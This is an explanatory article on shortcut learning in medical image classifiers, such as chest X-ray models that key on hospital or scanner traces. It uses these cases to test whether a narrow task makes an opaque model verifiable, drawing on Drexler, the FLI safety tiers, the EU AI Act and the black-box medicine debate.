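# Shortcut learning in medical imaging models and the claim that a narrow task makes opaque AI verifiable

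## What is a narrow medical imaging model, and what is a shortcut?

A medical imaging model is a computer program that takes a picture of the body, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a judgement about it, usually a number for how likely some disease is. Most are narrow, meaning that developers built each one for a single task, such as detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Nearly all recent ones are also opaque, because they are neural networks that turn pixels into a score using millions of learned numbers, which people cannot read as reasons for the score. Researchers have documented a fault called shortcut learning in many of these models. A model with this fault does well on test images but relies partly or wholly on something other than the disease, such as a text label in the corner of the film that happens to appear more often on sick patients' images.

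Shortcut learning bears on a claim some writers make in AI safety, that limiting an opaque model's task lets people know and check its behaviour (the scope claim). Medical image classifiers are a good test of this claim because each performs one task on one kind of image, and researchers have examined many of them closely.

### How a chest X-ray classifier is made

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, described a pneumonia detector built in a typical way. They started from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Every image needed a label, pneumonia or no pneumonia. Having radiologists reread them all would have been expensive, so the labels came from software that searched the radiologists' existing reports.

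*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second large collection, 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, and explained how a program of this kind works. Its labeler searches the summary of each report for phrases on a list that radiologists drew up. It then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention of a finding as positive (present), negative (absent) or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one label per finding. The label is blank if the report never mentions the finding. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) is labeled uncertain. A later labeler, *CheXbert* (2020), uses a language model for the same job.

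A label made this way records what a radiologist wrote, which may differ from what the patient had. In the CheXpert training data, 2.44% of studies have a positive label for pneumonia and 8.34% have an uncertain one, so uncertain labels outnumber positive ones by more than three to one. Partly for this reason, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to write "reference standard" instead of "ground truth".

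Then comes training. CheXNet is a network of 121 layers. It takes an image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and puts out one number, p, between 0 and 1. For each training image a formula compares p with the label y, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and returns a penalty:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the patient has pneumonia, the penalty is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1. An algorithm adjusts all the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process with the next batch of sixteen images. CheXNet's formula gives more weight to errors on the rarer class, because otherwise a network could keep the penalty fairly low by calling everyone healthy. The network's only information about what pneumonia is comes from the images and their labels, which are ones and zeros.

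Rajpurkar and colleagues used 98,637 images to train the network, 6,351 to choose among versions of it, and 420 for the final test. No patient appeared in more than one group.

### What the scores mean

Suppose ten people have chest X-rays and two of them have pneumonia. The prevalence, or share of the group with the disease, is 20%. A model gives the two sick patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4. The eight healthy ones get 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

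A hospital has to pick a threshold to act on these numbers. At 0.5, the model flags one of the two sick patients, so its sensitivity (the share of sick people it catches) is 50%. It correctly clears seven of the eight healthy people, so its specificity is 87.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35, without changing the model, raises sensitivity to 100% with no loss of specificity.

Researchers therefore prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold, usually AUC (also written AUROC). AUC is the fraction of all possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the sick patient has the higher score. There are sixteen pairs here. The sick patient at 0.9 scores higher than all eight healthy patients, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than seven, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When Rajpurkar and colleagues extended CheXNet to fourteen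 findings, it reached an AUC of 0.77 for pneumonia and 0.89 for pneumothorax on held-out images.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUC unchanged, even though a patient at extreme risk would then look safe. AUC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten patients with a score of 0.1 are ill. The ten scores above average 0.30 in a group where only 20% are ill, so this model overstates risk despite its good AUC. CheXNet's weighting can also inflate risk estimates, because the score with the lowest average loss for an image that carries no information is 0.5, however rare pneumonia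 is.

Models with almost identical AUCs can lead to very different treatment decisions if one is poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite two British models of heart disease risk with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206. They also explain that a model can lose its calibration when it is used in a new setting, because one developed where a disease is common will tend to overestimate risk where the disease is rarer.

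### Internal, external and subgroup tests

All of these figures depend on which patients are in the test. An internal test uses images that were held out from training but come from the same source, like CheXNet's 420 test images. An external test uses images from hospitals that supplied no training data. (Many papers call both "validation", but Tejani and colleagues discourage the word because machine learning researchers also use it for tuning a model.) A subgroup test reports results separately for different groups, such as older and younger patients, or patients with and without a chest drain, because an average over all patients can hide a group for whom the model hardly works. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) complained that researchers report high benchmark scores without subgroup tests.

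### How a shortcut differs from overfitting

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem the name most of the field now uses. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions, such as the real world. Writers on medical imaging often use "shortcut" to mean the feature such a rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease.

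"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes moved to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. At least three rules therefore solve the task, based on position, shape or the number of white pixels, and no test on pictures from the same source can show which one a network has learned.

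Overfitting shows up on an internal test, whereas a shortcut does not. An overfitted model has learned random quirks of its training images. Held-out images lack those quirks, even when they come from the same hospital, so the model does badly on the test and its developer finds out. A shortcut is a pattern in the source as a whole, so it is also present in the held-out images and the model does well on the test. Its performance suffers only where the link between the feature and the disease changes.

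A hypothetical example shows how a model can test well using only a shortcut. A hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of them from patients with pneumonia. For some administrative reason, a text label appears on 160 of the 200 pneumonia films and 80 of the other 800. Suppose a model uses only this label. Pneumonia is present in 67% of the 240 films with a label and 5% of the 760 without one, so the model gives scores of 0.67 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, its sensitivity on an internal test is about 80% and its specificity about 90%. Its AUC is 0.85, counting ties as half. It is also well calibrated, because about 67% of patients with a score of 0.67 have pneumonia. At a second hospital with the same rate of pneumonia but no text labels, the model gives every patient 0.05, so its sensitivity is zero and its AUC is 0.5.

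More data from the first hospital would cure overfitting, since random quirks average out in a larger sample, but it would not remove the shortcut, because the new films would carry the text labels in the same proportions. The usual practice of training several versions and keeping the best does not remove it either. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes, the images developers use to choose a version often contain the same false link, so the shortcut survives the selection. An external test is more likely to catch the shortcut, but the model would still pass if the second hospital put text labels on its films in the same way.

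### Why training rewards any feature that predicts

The penalty formula uses only the model's score and the correct label, not how the model arrived at the score. A score of 0.9 based on a text label in the image therefore gets the same penalty as a score of 0.9 based on a cloudy lung. More generally, Geirhos and colleagues write that a network trained to tell classes apart can use any feature that is sufficient to do so in its training data. A doctor would disregard the text label, but the training data doesn't include that judgment.

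That explains why a network can learn a shortcut. It is harder to explain why networks so often do when the images also show the real signs of disease, and the existing answers are partial. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the common penalty formula encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that networks tend to rely on the shortcut when the proper features are noisier than it is. This seems likely in chest X-rays, because a printed letter is crisp and always looks the same, while pneumonia, as Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge, is often vague on film and easy to mistake for other conditions. The survey also notes that a large network may memorise the training images that the shortcut gets wrong. In the invented hospital, those are the 40 pneumonia films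 without a text label and the 80 healthy films with one. A network that memorised these 120 films and used the label for the rest would classify every training film correctly without having learned anything about pneumonia.

A model may rely only partly on a shortcut, though. In *Mask of Truth*, a study of which image regions models depend on, a model for detecting enlarged hearts used both the heart and the pacemaker.

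### Other names, and a question of definition

Much of the literature on shortcuts uses other names, such as "spurious correlations" in statistics and the "Clever Hans effect." Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to his questioners' faces, and he could not answer when he could not see a face. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues) reviewed 173 papers on the effect and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging don't test for the problem or report on it. Some authors also call shortcuts confounders, but it helps to distinguish the two. A confounder is a variable linked both to the image and to how common the disease is. For example, if a disease is more common at one hospital, the hospital is a confounder and the mark it leaves on the film is the shortcut.

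Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the question the model is meant to answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a model that sorts birds into land birds and water birds. The background is a shortcut if the question is about the bird's body, but valid evidence if the question is about where the bird lives. The survey also separates spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from how someone gathered the data. Patients with an enlarged heart may really be more likely to have a pacemaker, and a more careful sample of patients would not remove that correlation. Better data collection could remove a correlation that appears only because a developer took most of the sick patients from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another.

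### The kinds of shortcut in medical images

The documented shortcuts fall into four broad kinds.

- **Site and scanner:** hospitals and machines leave traces in resolution, noise and processing, and these predict the label wherever one site or machine sees more of the sick patients.
- **Treatment:** drains, tubes and pacemakers show up on the film, and since people get them because they are ill, the device predicts the disease.
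- **Markings:** text labels, rulers, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, and a surgeon's ink on the skin can all be more common on images of one class.
- **Demographics:** age, sex and race leave traces in images, and a model can use those traces in place of signs of disease if the disease is more common in one group.

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists examples of all four. Using a single machine does not necessarily remove site and scanner shortcuts. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of scanners that combine light and sound, warns that a single device changes over time as its sensors age and its software is updated. If a team scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers months later, the sensor's age could predict the disease.

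Some kinds of shortcut are also easier for a person to notice than others. Anyone who looks at the film can see a pacemaker and wonder whether the model is using it. Scanner noise is harder to see, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that networks can exploit cues in medical images that are not obvious to humans.

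## Why would a narrow task make an opaque model safe to trust?

People cannot read a chest X-ray network's reasons from its internal numbers, so they need other grounds for trusting it. Some writers on AI safety find those grounds in the narrowness of its task. The fullest version of this argument comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who had much more powerful systems in mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that very capable AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded job such as translating text or planning a route, rather than the single agent with its own goals that people commonly imagine. Many of these services would be neural networks whose inner workings nobody would understand. Drexler argues that people can still know a good deal about what a system is able to do without knowing how it does it, which he calls "functional transparency".

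### Drexler's argument

Drexler accepts that neural networks are opaque and may stay that way. His case rests on limits that hold whatever the internal numbers mean.

One limit on an opaque system is that it can output only information it was given, in training or in use, or could infer from what it was given. A network given only X-rays and their labels cannot output the patients' phone numbers. Inference also has limits. In Drexler's example, a system with knowledge of physics but no exposure to language could not infer a Wikipedia article. The limit on information also applies to a chain of systems, because a component cannot pass on information it never had, even if the components communicate in a code that no person can read.

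A narrow task limits a system's skills in a similar way. Drexler holds that abilities far from the task will be "reliably absent", even if it may be hard to say exactly where the system's abilities end. For example, a vision system will not be able to prove theorems, nor a translation system to drive a car.

Drexler argues that stronger optimisation, the process of adjusting a system to do better by some measure, can make a system less dangerous when its task is bounded, although people who worry about AI often assume the opposite. Designing a system for one purpose can rule out others, as a car built for racing cannot carry a busload of passengers. Extra abilities take up memory and computing time, so a process that penalises the use of those resources will tend to remove them. Drexler says the argument requires an objective that is limited in time, space and scope, and that penalises resource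 use and side effects. CheXNet, the pneumonia detector, meets the second condition only loosely. Its penalty formula doesn't count computing, so the only pressure against extra abilities comes from the network's fixed size and the time its developers were willing to spend.

Drexler uses machine translation to show that a system can have very broad knowledge while its behaviour stays within the bounds of a narrow task. Google trained its translation networks on tens of millions of sentence pairs about every kind of subject. A single network handled twelve language pairs, and researchers found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns in different languages. The network had apparently developed a way to represent meaning that nobody had designed. But it still only turned text into other text, and developers could be sure of that without knowing what the network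 had learned.

More importantly for medicine, Drexler notes that nobody wrote a formal definition of what it means to translate. The training data, the objective and resource limits define the task implicitly. The same is true of a pneumonia detector. Its developers would describe the task as detecting pneumonia, but the model is trained on one particular collection, where it is rewarded for giving high scores to films whose reports mention pneumonia. If a text label appears mostly on those films, reading the label is part of the task as training defines it.

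Drexler's argument therefore does not rule out shortcuts. He allows that a system might perform tasks its developers don't know about, and excludes only those that both take a lot of computation and are irrelevant to its objective. A shortcut usually takes little computation, and it is highly relevant to the objective because it lowers the penalty. The same training pressure that would remove theorem-proving from a pneumonia detector would favour reading the text label.

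None of this contradicts Drexler, because he does not claim that a system's answers within its task will be correct. He writes that experience will show which kinds of system are reliable and which fail, and he lists control measures without claiming that any of them is sufficient. He also warns that dividing AI into services "by no means guarantees" good behaviour. His framework does offer testers one advantage, which is that digital systems can keep learning separate from use. Developers can therefore stop a model's training before they test it and then deploy exactly the model they tested, although the hospital around it may still change.

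### Four meanings of "narrow"

A model can be narrow in its output, its set of labels, its training data or the range of inputs it receives in use, and a model that is narrow in one of these ways is not always narrow in the others.

CheXNet's pneumonia detector outputs only a single score. This narrow output limits the harm it can do directly, since it cannot prescribe a drug or write a misleading letter. But the score also hides how the model reached it, whereas a description of the image findings might reveal reliance on a shortcut.

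Its label set is also narrow, because each training film is labeled only as pneumonia or not pneumonia. This makes the model easy to score but leaves out distinctions a doctor would make. For example, if another model's labels record only whether a patient has a collapsed lung, nothing in training teaches the model to distinguish the collapsed lung from the drain that treats it.

Training data can be narrow in that they all come from one hospital. A model trained on such data cannot learn to tell sick patients from healthy ones by recognising their hospital, because it is the same for everyone. The model can still learn any practice at that hospital that goes along with the disease, and its developers have no films from other hospitals that could reveal the problem. CheXNet's task was narrow, but its data were not entirely so, because its developers started from a network already trained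 on everyday photographs.

The range of inputs is the hardest to keep narrow, even for a category as specific as frontal chest X-rays. CheXNet receives 50,176 pixels per image, and with 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 120,000 digits. Almost none of them look like X-rays, but real films still vary with the patient's build, the machine, the angle, the software and whatever staff have attached to the patient, so a developer can test only a sample of the combinations.

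A hospital could try to narrow the inputs by using a model only where someone has tested it. In the invented hospital with the text labels, a model that reads only the label would keep catching about 80% of cases as long as staff kept their habits. Restricting the model to that hospital would therefore keep its average performance stable, but the model would still miss the patients with pneumonia whose films had no text label.

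### How policy proposals use narrowness

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed safety rules that depend partly on how narrow a system is. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) rates systems on autonomy (acting without much human oversight), generality (breadth of tasks and ability to learn new ones) and intelligence (skill at the tasks a system does best). The rules are stricter for systems that rate highly on more of these. A separate top tier depends on computing power.

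| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Safety audits by national authorities, including attempts to make the system fail, with and without access to its inner workings |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of a company assessment that puts a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
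| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a formal proof that the system meets its specifications |
| 4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The institute does not assign cancer classifiers to a tier, but its definitions imply one. It lists image classifiers among systems without strong autonomy. A model that only scores mammograms is not general either, since it cannot do tasks outside its training. That leaves intelligence, which the institute defines as matching human experts at the system's best task. A classifier that reads mammograms as well as a radiologist would therefore be in Tier 1, alongside the protein-folding program AlphaFold, and would need an audit, while a less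 accurate one would be in Tier 0 and face no requirements.

This is an odd result for medicine, where a weak classifier can do more harm than a good one. The tiers reflect the institute's main concern, losing control of very capable systems, and a poor cancer classifier doesn't pose that threat. Shortcuts also make the tier harder to determine, because it depends on how well the model performs, and a shortcut can make performance vary with where it is measured. The same classifier could match experts on films from its own hospital but fall well short on films from another, which would put it in Tier 1 by the first test and Tier 0 by the second.

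Tier 4 would ban any system above the computing limits, with no exemption for narrow ones, until countries agreed to lift the ban. A medical classifier would hardly need an exemption, since training one takes a tiny fraction of the computing power those limits allow.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, makes a broader case in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*. He wants humanity not to build AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable all at once, and to build "Tool AI", which people can control, instead. He thinks such tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI, including faster medical research. He considers capable but narrow systems among the least problematic.

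Aguirre cautions that a tool is not inherently safe, only not inherently unsafe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. He acknowledges that narrow systems with superhuman skill may be weak in unusual cases because they are narrow. He also thinks that tools need guarantees to the extent that they act autonomously. A guarantee, as he uses the term, is a probability with a reason to believe it.

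That definition is useful for medical models, including ones that only advise a doctor. A developer at the invented hospital could offer the model's 80% sensitivity as the number and an internal test as the reason to believe it. That guarantee would hold for the hospital's own films but not at the second hospital, where the films have no text labels. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof could eventually supply much stronger reasons, and it may well work for a property such as "a person can shut this program down". It is harder to see what one would prove about a pneumonia detector, because a proof needs an exact statement of the correct answer for every image. Developers train these networks because nobody can write down what pneumonia looks like in pixels.

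### The European exemption for narrow tasks

European law also gives narrow tasks special treatment, but medical devices don't benefit from it. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives opacity as a reason for such rules, since it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision.

Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's current wording, under which a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs an outside assessment. Or it may have a listed sensitive use, such as filtering job applications. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, and one ground for exemption is that it performs "a narrow procedural task". The European Union's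 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change that phrase from the older text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page.

The exemption applies only to the list of uses. Medical devices fall under the product route because both EU device regulations are among the safety laws in question, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out. Software that informs a diagnosis generally needs an outside assessment under those regulations. The exemption therefore does not cover a cancer classifier sold as a medical device, however narrow its task. The extra duties for AI in such products begin on August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

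The exemption comes close to medicine only in emergency patient triage, or deciding who needs care first, which is on the list of sensitive uses. A program that only rearranged triage notes into a table might qualify, since the law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. A program that ranked patients by how ill they looked on X-ray would have too much influence on the decision to qualify. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the exemptions narrowly, according to another law firm, Cuatrecasas.

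In this part of the Act, a narrow task counts in a system's favour only when little depends on the result. The law does not treat narrowness as evidence that the system works. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list false negatives and false positives, the mistakes a narrow medical classifier makes, among the failures that can make part of a product a safety component.

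### The dispute over black-box medicine

People in medicine disagree about whether doctors need explanations from opaque models or only good test results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argued that they need only good test results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they use lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still unclear. Evidence that these drugs helped patients was enough. London thinks the same standard should apply to diagnostic models, and that giving up accuracy to get an explanation could harm patients. He also wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks for which its accuracy has been verified, which makes his position a medical version of the scope claim.

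The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a classifier's input changes with the brand of scanner and the way staff label their films, while aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital. Drug trials can also mislead because patients differ, but a classifier's results at one hospital may be a poorer guide to the next than a drug trial's.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care*. They argued that existing explanation methods cannot tell a doctor whether to trust a particular decision. A heat map, for example, colours the areas of an image that most affected the score. If it highlights part of a lung, the doctor still doesn't know whether the model responded to cloudy tissue or to something else in the same area, and may assume it responded to what a doctor would look for. They recommended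 thorough internal and external testing as a more direct way to establish that a model works.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, agreed that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but she concluded that developers should instead build models that people can read from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the same as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She denies that readable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or number of previous arrests. Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself. For these, she describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and show the user which parts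 matched.

The two sides differ over how to find a fault that nobody suspected. External testing can reveal such a shortcut, but only if the new hospital differs in a way that makes the shortcut fail. With a readable model, a doctor could see that it had matched a printed letter instead of a lung, and could reject it without data from a second hospital. But the doctor has to recognise what the model is matching, and a faint pattern of scanner noise might mean nothing to anyone who looked at it. Rudin's approach therefore seems more promising for text labels and pacemakers than for traces left by the scanner.

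### The three parts of the scope claim

The idea that a narrow task makes an opaque model safe to trust combines three claims: the model has no skills far from its task, its developers know what information it uses, and testing can establish how it behaves within the task. Drexler argues for the absence of distant skills and for limits on information. London's position and that of Ghassemi and colleagues depend on testing. Each claim could be true while the others were false, and each needs different evidence.

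The claim that a narrow model lacks skills far from its task is the easiest to defend. A model that returns one number has no means of writing an email, whatever its internal numbers encode. Finding a narrow model with a useful ability far from its training, usable without extensive retraining, would be evidence against the claim. The claim is vaguer for abilities close to the task. Recognising which hospital took an X-ray is a different task from detecting pneumonia, but it uses the same images and much the same visual skills, so Drexler's argument gives no reason to expect a pneumonia model to lack that ability.

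It is harder to tell whether developers know what information a model uses. Drexler's principle sets an outer limit, since a model cannot use information it never receives. But an image classifier receives everything in the image, including details that no person has noticed. Drexler also suggests training a second network to extract a particular kind of information from the first one's internal patterns. If the second network can recover which hospital an image came from, the first has encoded that information, but it may not use it when scoring pneumonia. To show use, a researcher has to change the hospital's traces while keeping the disease the same, and see whether the score changes. The claim would gain support if researchers repeatedly looked for unexpected information in narrow models and found that the scores did not depend on it, and would lose support if models often relied on information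 that surprised their developers. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence, because researchers can look only for information they have thought of.

The claim about testing matters most to patients. It does not follow from the other two, since a model could have no distant skills and use only the lungs, yet still be bad at recognising pneumonia. But knowing what information a model uses would make testing much easier, because developers would know which conditions to vary. Without that knowledge, they have to hope that their test patients differ from the training patients in the ways that matter. A small test can also miss rare failures by chance. The best support for the claim would be a record of models whose internal test results correctly predicted their performance at new hospitals, including for patients in whom a likely shortcut points to the wrong answer. Pairs of models with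 the same internal results but very different results elsewhere would be evidence against it, because a developer with only the internal test could not have known which model to use.

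## Can a model read the hospital or scanner instead of the disease?

It can, and the best-known demonstration used a close copy of CheXNet. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks of the same design and tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They knew of no earlier study that had checked whether such X-ray networks worked at other hospitals. The networks are now old and a poor guide to the quality of current products. But recognizing the hospital inflated their test scores for an arithmetic reason that applies to any model tested on pooled data from hospitals with different disease rates.

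### One pneumonia detector, three hospital systems

The team gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays. Most came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland and were part of ChestX-ray14, the dataset used to train CheXNet. Another 42,396 came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 came from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

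Part of that difference came from the patients. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff take to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas everyone in the Indiana collection was an outpatient. The labels probably contributed too. Mount Sinai's labeling software counted a film as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser rule than was used for the other two collections.

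Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. These are their AUCs on held-out films:

| Training films | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals has the highest AUC in the table, 0.931 on the pooled internal test. A developer who ran only that test would have missed its lower AUC of 0.815 at Indiana. More surprisingly, its AUC on the pooled test was higher than on either hospital's films alone (0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH).

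### What the hospital alone is worth

AUC compares patients in pairs, one sick and one healthy, and in a pooled test the two can come from different hospitals. A rule could ignore the film and give every Mount Sinai patient the same high score and every NIH patient the same low score. Let a be the share of all sick patients who come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of all healthy patients who do.

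The rule ranks a pair correctly when the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, which happens in a(1 − b) of pairs. When both patients come from the same hospital, their scores tie and the pair counts as half. When the sick patient is from the NIH and the healthy one from Mount Sinai, the rule is wrong and the pair counts as nothing. Adding these up gives:

AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b)/2

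Mount Sinai had 14,515 of the 15,868 films with pneumonia, so a is 0.915. It had 27,881 of the 138,648 films without pneumonia, so b is 0.201. The formula gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues applied the same rule to their test films, a sample of the full set, and got 0.861. Within either hospital, the rule gives every film the same score, so its AUC there is 0.5.

The same counts explain the AUC of 0.931. In about 73% of pairs in the pooled data, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH. In another 25%, both are from the same hospital, and the network's AUC on those pairs was only 0.805 or 0.733, depending on the hospital. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have correctly ranked roughly 98% or more of the pairs from different hospitals. None of the networks came near that when comparing patients from a single hospital.

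So the figure of 0.931 is correct, but it measures performance on a task that no doctor has. A doctor at Mount Sinai needs to tell sick Mount Sinai patients from healthy ones, and at that task the network's AUC is 0.805.

Despite the shortcut, the network's AUC at each training hospital was within 0.02 of that of the network trained on that hospital alone, and at Indiana it scored higher than either of them. Only 39 Indiana films had pneumonia, so its AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. AUC does not measure calibration, which was poor across sites in this study. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted and actual risk rise in step, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. A threshold that suits one hospital could therefore miss sick patients at another, unless someone recalibrates the scores for each hospital.

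The network trained only on Mount Sinai films reached an AUC of 0.862 on the pooled test, higher than its AUC at either hospital, yet it could not have learned from those films that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia. The Mount Sinai patients may have had more visible disease, or the network may have responded to traces of portable equipment. A gap between pooled and separate AUCs therefore shows that a model scores one hospital's patients higher, but doesn't explain why.

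### The metal token

Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from the pneumonia detectors, to identify the hospital system each film came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH films, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of the Indiana films. The films therefore contain information about their origin, which a pneumonia detector could use if doing so lowered the penalty in training.

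Heat maps of the network that identified the hospital highlighted the corners of the films. Radiology technicians place a small metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens often differed between hospitals. A developer who saw those heat maps might have cropped out the tokens and considered the problem solved.

That would not have worked. The researchers divided each film into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region indicated that the film came from the NIH. Across 100 NIH films, an average of 35.7 regions per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and no film had fewer than 21 such regions. The researchers suspected that this was due to differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

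A region deep inside a neural network also takes in information from the surrounding image, so the token might have influenced the regions around it. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by training networks to identify which of four public X-ray collections a film came from, using only a square cut from the middle of the film. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The networks were right 99.4% of the time with a square 128 pixels wide, 90.4% at 32 pixels, and 73% at 8 pixels, which is far too small to show a lung. Trimming the corners of a film would not remove this trace of its source.

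### Changing prevalence on purpose

Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia detectors use the hospital as a cue when it helps predict the disease. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large hospitals. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and pneumonia was equally common in men and women. Only the split of cases between the hospitals differed. They trained a new network on each set and tested it on held-out films with the same split, then on the Indiana films.

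The third column below applies the formula above to each split, to show what the hospital alone is worth.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

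When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the internal and Indiana results were almost identical. Every imbalance raised the internal AUC, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because a difference in how visible pneumonia was at Mount Sinai could not explain why the AUC rose in both cases.

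The decline at Indiana is less certain, because with only 39 cases the margins of error are wide and the ranges for the five networks overlap. But the networks' ranking by internal AUC is the exact reverse of their ranking at Indiana, so a developer who chose the network with the highest internal AUC would have picked the one that performed worst on Indiana's patients. This counts against the idea that internal testing can establish how a narrow model behaves.

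### Two departments of one hospital

The problem can persist within a single hospital, because departments may use different imaging equipment. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify whether portable films from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. It classified all 6,254 test films correctly. The wards had used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department Fujifilm machines, whose images were stored with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and carried their own style of text. The researchers noticed these differences only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

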